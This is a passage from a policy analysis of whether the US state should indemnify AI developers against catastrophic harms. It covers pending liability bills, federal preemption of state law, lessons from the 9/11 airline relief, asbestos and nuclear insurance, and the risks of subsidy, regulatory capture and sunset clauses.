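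The change may be smaller than it looks. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading written for the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that the blueprint states this idea as a single principle and never defines "severe risk". The blueprint is much more detailed about replacing state laws with federal ones. A rule against a *blanket* safe harbour could still permit a conditional one, which is how Tech Newsday describes the protection in SB 3444.

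Several federal proposals would make developers easier to sue:

- **The AI LEAD Act** would classify AI systems as products. When introducing it in September 2025, Hawley compared a harmful AI system to a defective toy car, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for a claim.
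- **Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft** of March 2026 would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to prove that a better one existed, Mondaq reports.
- **A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy** would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*.
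- **The draft CLAIM Act** from Representative Lori Trahan would help third parties sue developers, reports Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. This matters for catastrophes because most victims would have no contract with the developer.

Other proposals focus on safety duties and affect liability indirectly. In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

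Federal law could also displace state liability rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models while preserving general state law. The bill that grew out of it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar new state obligations on developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly spares general laws that do not target AI developers, which would include ordinary negligence law.

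The Future of Life Institute's bill targets AI developers, so that exception would not protect it. But strict liability does not clearly fall into any of the three areas, so the institute could argue that states may still adopt it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). She had not yet released the text.

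The November elections strengthened the supporters of liability. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259–173 or more in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Democrats were preparing bills on testing, consumer protection and company liability. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Trump still opposed anything that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain under divided government.

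The administration also softened its position in one respect in November, when members of Trump's AI task force proposed the 12-month limit, described earlier, on liability for cybersecurity incidents.

### Preparing a backstop and waiting

CSIS wants Congress to write a federal backstop now but introduce it in stages, mainly because nobody yet has the data to set good terms. A national database of AI incidents would come first, because it is the cheapest of the think tank's four recommendations and the others depend on it. A state that commits before it understands the risk may choose a bad limit or fee that the industry will then defend.

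Waiting also gives private insurers time to develop products without public competition. If they learned to cover losses of several billion dollars, the state could start paying at a higher level of loss. But a catastrophe may come first. Congress took more than 14 months after the attacks of September 2001 to create the terrorism insurance programme. An AI law written after a disaster could not change the precautions developers had taken before it, and victims would have to wait while Congress negotiated.

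A state could reduce this cost by adopting some parts of the scheme immediately and deciding later how much public money to commit. Rules on who is liable, incident reporting and access for inspectors could come first, because they would be useful even if the state never offered an indemnity.

CSIS is also concerned about competition with China, which issued guidelines on technology insurance in March 2026. It says the Chinese government treats insurance as a tool of industrial policy, with measures to make AI cover for businesses more available, affordable and effective in order to speed up the use of AI across the economy. In the United States, by contrast, CSIS says insurers' exclusions may be slowing adoption by accident. It does not, however, recommend copying China's reliance on state insurers.

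China's policy is therefore a weak precedent for an indemnity against catastrophic harm. Support for factories' insurance against faulty AI systems can succeed if more factories use AI, but a catastrophe indemnity should also be judged by whether it makes developers more careful. Supporting ordinary insurance could still leave the state covering a catastrophe, because a state that owned the insurers would bear much of the loss if one model failed across the economy.

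### A promise that may already exist

The strongest argument for indemnifying AI developers now is that the public already bears much of the risk. Governments rescue disaster victims and vital industries, so developers have some public protection without paying for it. Cristian Trout's proposed indemnity programme would make this protection explicit and charge developers for it. The state could then demand safety measures in advance in return for the indemnity, instead of negotiating with a company on the verge of collapse.

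The aftermath of the September 2001 attacks supports this argument. Eleven days after the attacks, a new law gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and limited their liability for the attacks to their insurance cover. It also created a public fund, which paid about $7 billion to injured people and bereaved families who gave up their right to sue. The airlines had paid nothing in advance for this help.

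Governments do not always step in when companies cannot cover the harm they cause. Lawsuits over asbestos diseases have driven more than 100 American companies into bankruptcy, but a plan for a $140 billion national compensation fund stalled in the Senate in 2006. The trust that took over the debts of Johns-Manville, once the largest asbestos producer, pays about 5% of the value of each claim. However, asbestos victims fell ill separately over decades, and few people thought the economy depended on the companies. A government would be more likely to step in after a sudden, visible AI catastrophe caused by a company with military customers.

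Whether a rescue makes owners less careful also depends on whom it helps. If the state pays the victims after a developer goes bankrupt, the owners still lose everything, so they have as much reason to be careful as before. They have less reason only if they expect the state to save their investment. A state can save a vital company without saving its owners, as the US government did in 2009 when it kept General Motors in business while its old shareholders lost nearly everything. A government could similarly keep an important AI model running under new ownership.

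The table compares several arrangements for the $100 billion developer and the $500 billion catastrophe, using the same invented risk curve as before. In the second row, the state has a 50% chance of paying whatever the bankrupt developer cannot. The indemnities have a $10 billion deductible and 10% co-insurance.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk | Average yearly cost to taxpayers, after fees | Average yearly loss left with victims |
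|---|---|---|---|
| No promise and no rescue | 1.00% | $0 | $4.0 billion |
| No promise, but an even chance of relief for victims | 1.00% | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Free indemnity | 1.69% | $7.5 billion | $0 |
| Indemnity with a fee at a tenth of the true risk | 0.97% | $3.8 billion | $0 |
| Indemnity with a fully risk-priced fee | 0.20% | $0 | $0 |
| Risk-priced fee but no promise | 0.20% | $0.8 billion gain | $0.8 billion |

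An unwritten promise is a poor reason to indemnify developers for free, because a free indemnity costs taxpayers almost four times as much in this example. It is a better reason to charge developers for an indemnity, because if the fee captures even a tenth of the true risk, taxpayers and victims together lose slightly less than they would without a scheme. But the fee has to vary with each developer's precautions, and none of the proposals has shown that officials could measure those well enough.

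As the last row shows, a state could charge developers for the risk without indemnifying them. The fee gives developers a reason to be careful, while the indemnity ensures that victims are paid. Opponents who dislike guaranteeing a company's debts could therefore accept the fee and have a separate public fund pay victims. Developers would resist a charge that gave them nothing in return, so the state may have to offer the indemnity to get the fee adopted.

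Full liability would already lead a developer that could pay the whole $500 billion to reduce the risk to 0.2% and compensate every victim, so even a perfectly priced indemnity would add nothing. The case for an indemnity is strongest when a developer can cause far more damage than it can pay for.

### Subsidy, capture and faster development

A government that initially charges a fair price for an indemnity may not keep doing so. The US budget records most federal insurance programmes when money comes in or goes out, so an underpriced indemnity would appear to cost nothing until the first claim. Politicians could therefore subsidise the industry without cutting other spending. Years without a catastrophe would also make the fee look unnecessary, as happened with deposit insurance.

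Developers would also have good reason to push for a lower fee. In the example, the correct fee is about $880 million a year, so a 10% reduction would save a single developer about $88 million a year. By comparison, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI together paid $50 million to lobby the federal government between January and September 2025, according to Tech Newsday. Bessent warned the House committee about "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. A fixed formula and published risk estimates would make favours easier to detect, but officials would still rely on developers for much of the evidence.

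An indemnity could also speed up AI development by reassuring investors and customers. CSIS wants insurance to accelerate AI adoption, while those who fear a catastrophe would see faster development as a drawback. A free indemnity would encourage every project it covered, but a fee based on risk would discourage the most dangerous ones. The size of either effect is uncertain. In the example, a free indemnity is worth about $530 million a year to the developer, which is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the largest technology companies planned to spend on equipment and data centres in 2026.

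### Ending the promise

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. It forces a review but does not guarantee that the scheme will end. Congress expected the nuclear indemnity under the Price-Anderson Act to last ten years, but in 2024 it extended the Act to the end of 2065. The terrorism programme has also run well past its original three years. As an expiry date approaches, insurers prepare to withdraw and businesses warn of disruption, so renewal is the easiest choice. The federal riot insurance programme did close, but only after private reinsurers had returned.

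An AI indemnity would be harder to end cleanly, because a model can do harm years after its release. Suppose the scheme expires at the end of 2031 but continues to cover models released before then. If the law followed the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer that published its model's weights in December 2031 would remain liable for catastrophes until December 2036. The bill also gives victims six years from discovering an injury to sue, so new claims could arrive in 2042 or later. The state could instead exclude any harm that occurs after the expiry date. Victims injured in 2032 would then depend on what the developer could pay, even though the indemnity was in force when the model was released.

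The state could also reduce its share gradually, as Congress did for terrorism and nuclear power. Raising the deductible would do little to reduce the state's share of the largest losses. If the deductible rose from $10 billion to $50 billion, the state would still owe $405 billion after a $500 billion catastrophe, down from $441 billion. The $100 billion developer would owe $95 billion, almost everything it has, instead of $59 billion. A much larger reduction in the state's share would require other payers, such as private insurers or an industry pool.

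For taxpayers, the total limit matters more than the expiry date. A payment of $441 billion would equal about a quarter of the US federal deficit in 2025, and two such accidents in one year would cost about half of it. An AI scheme would need an annual limit, like the terrorism programme's, to keep payments within what the state could borrow. Victims whose losses exceeded the limit would depend on the developer's remaining assets or a new decision by Congress, so any scheme a state could afford would leave part of the unwritten promise in place.
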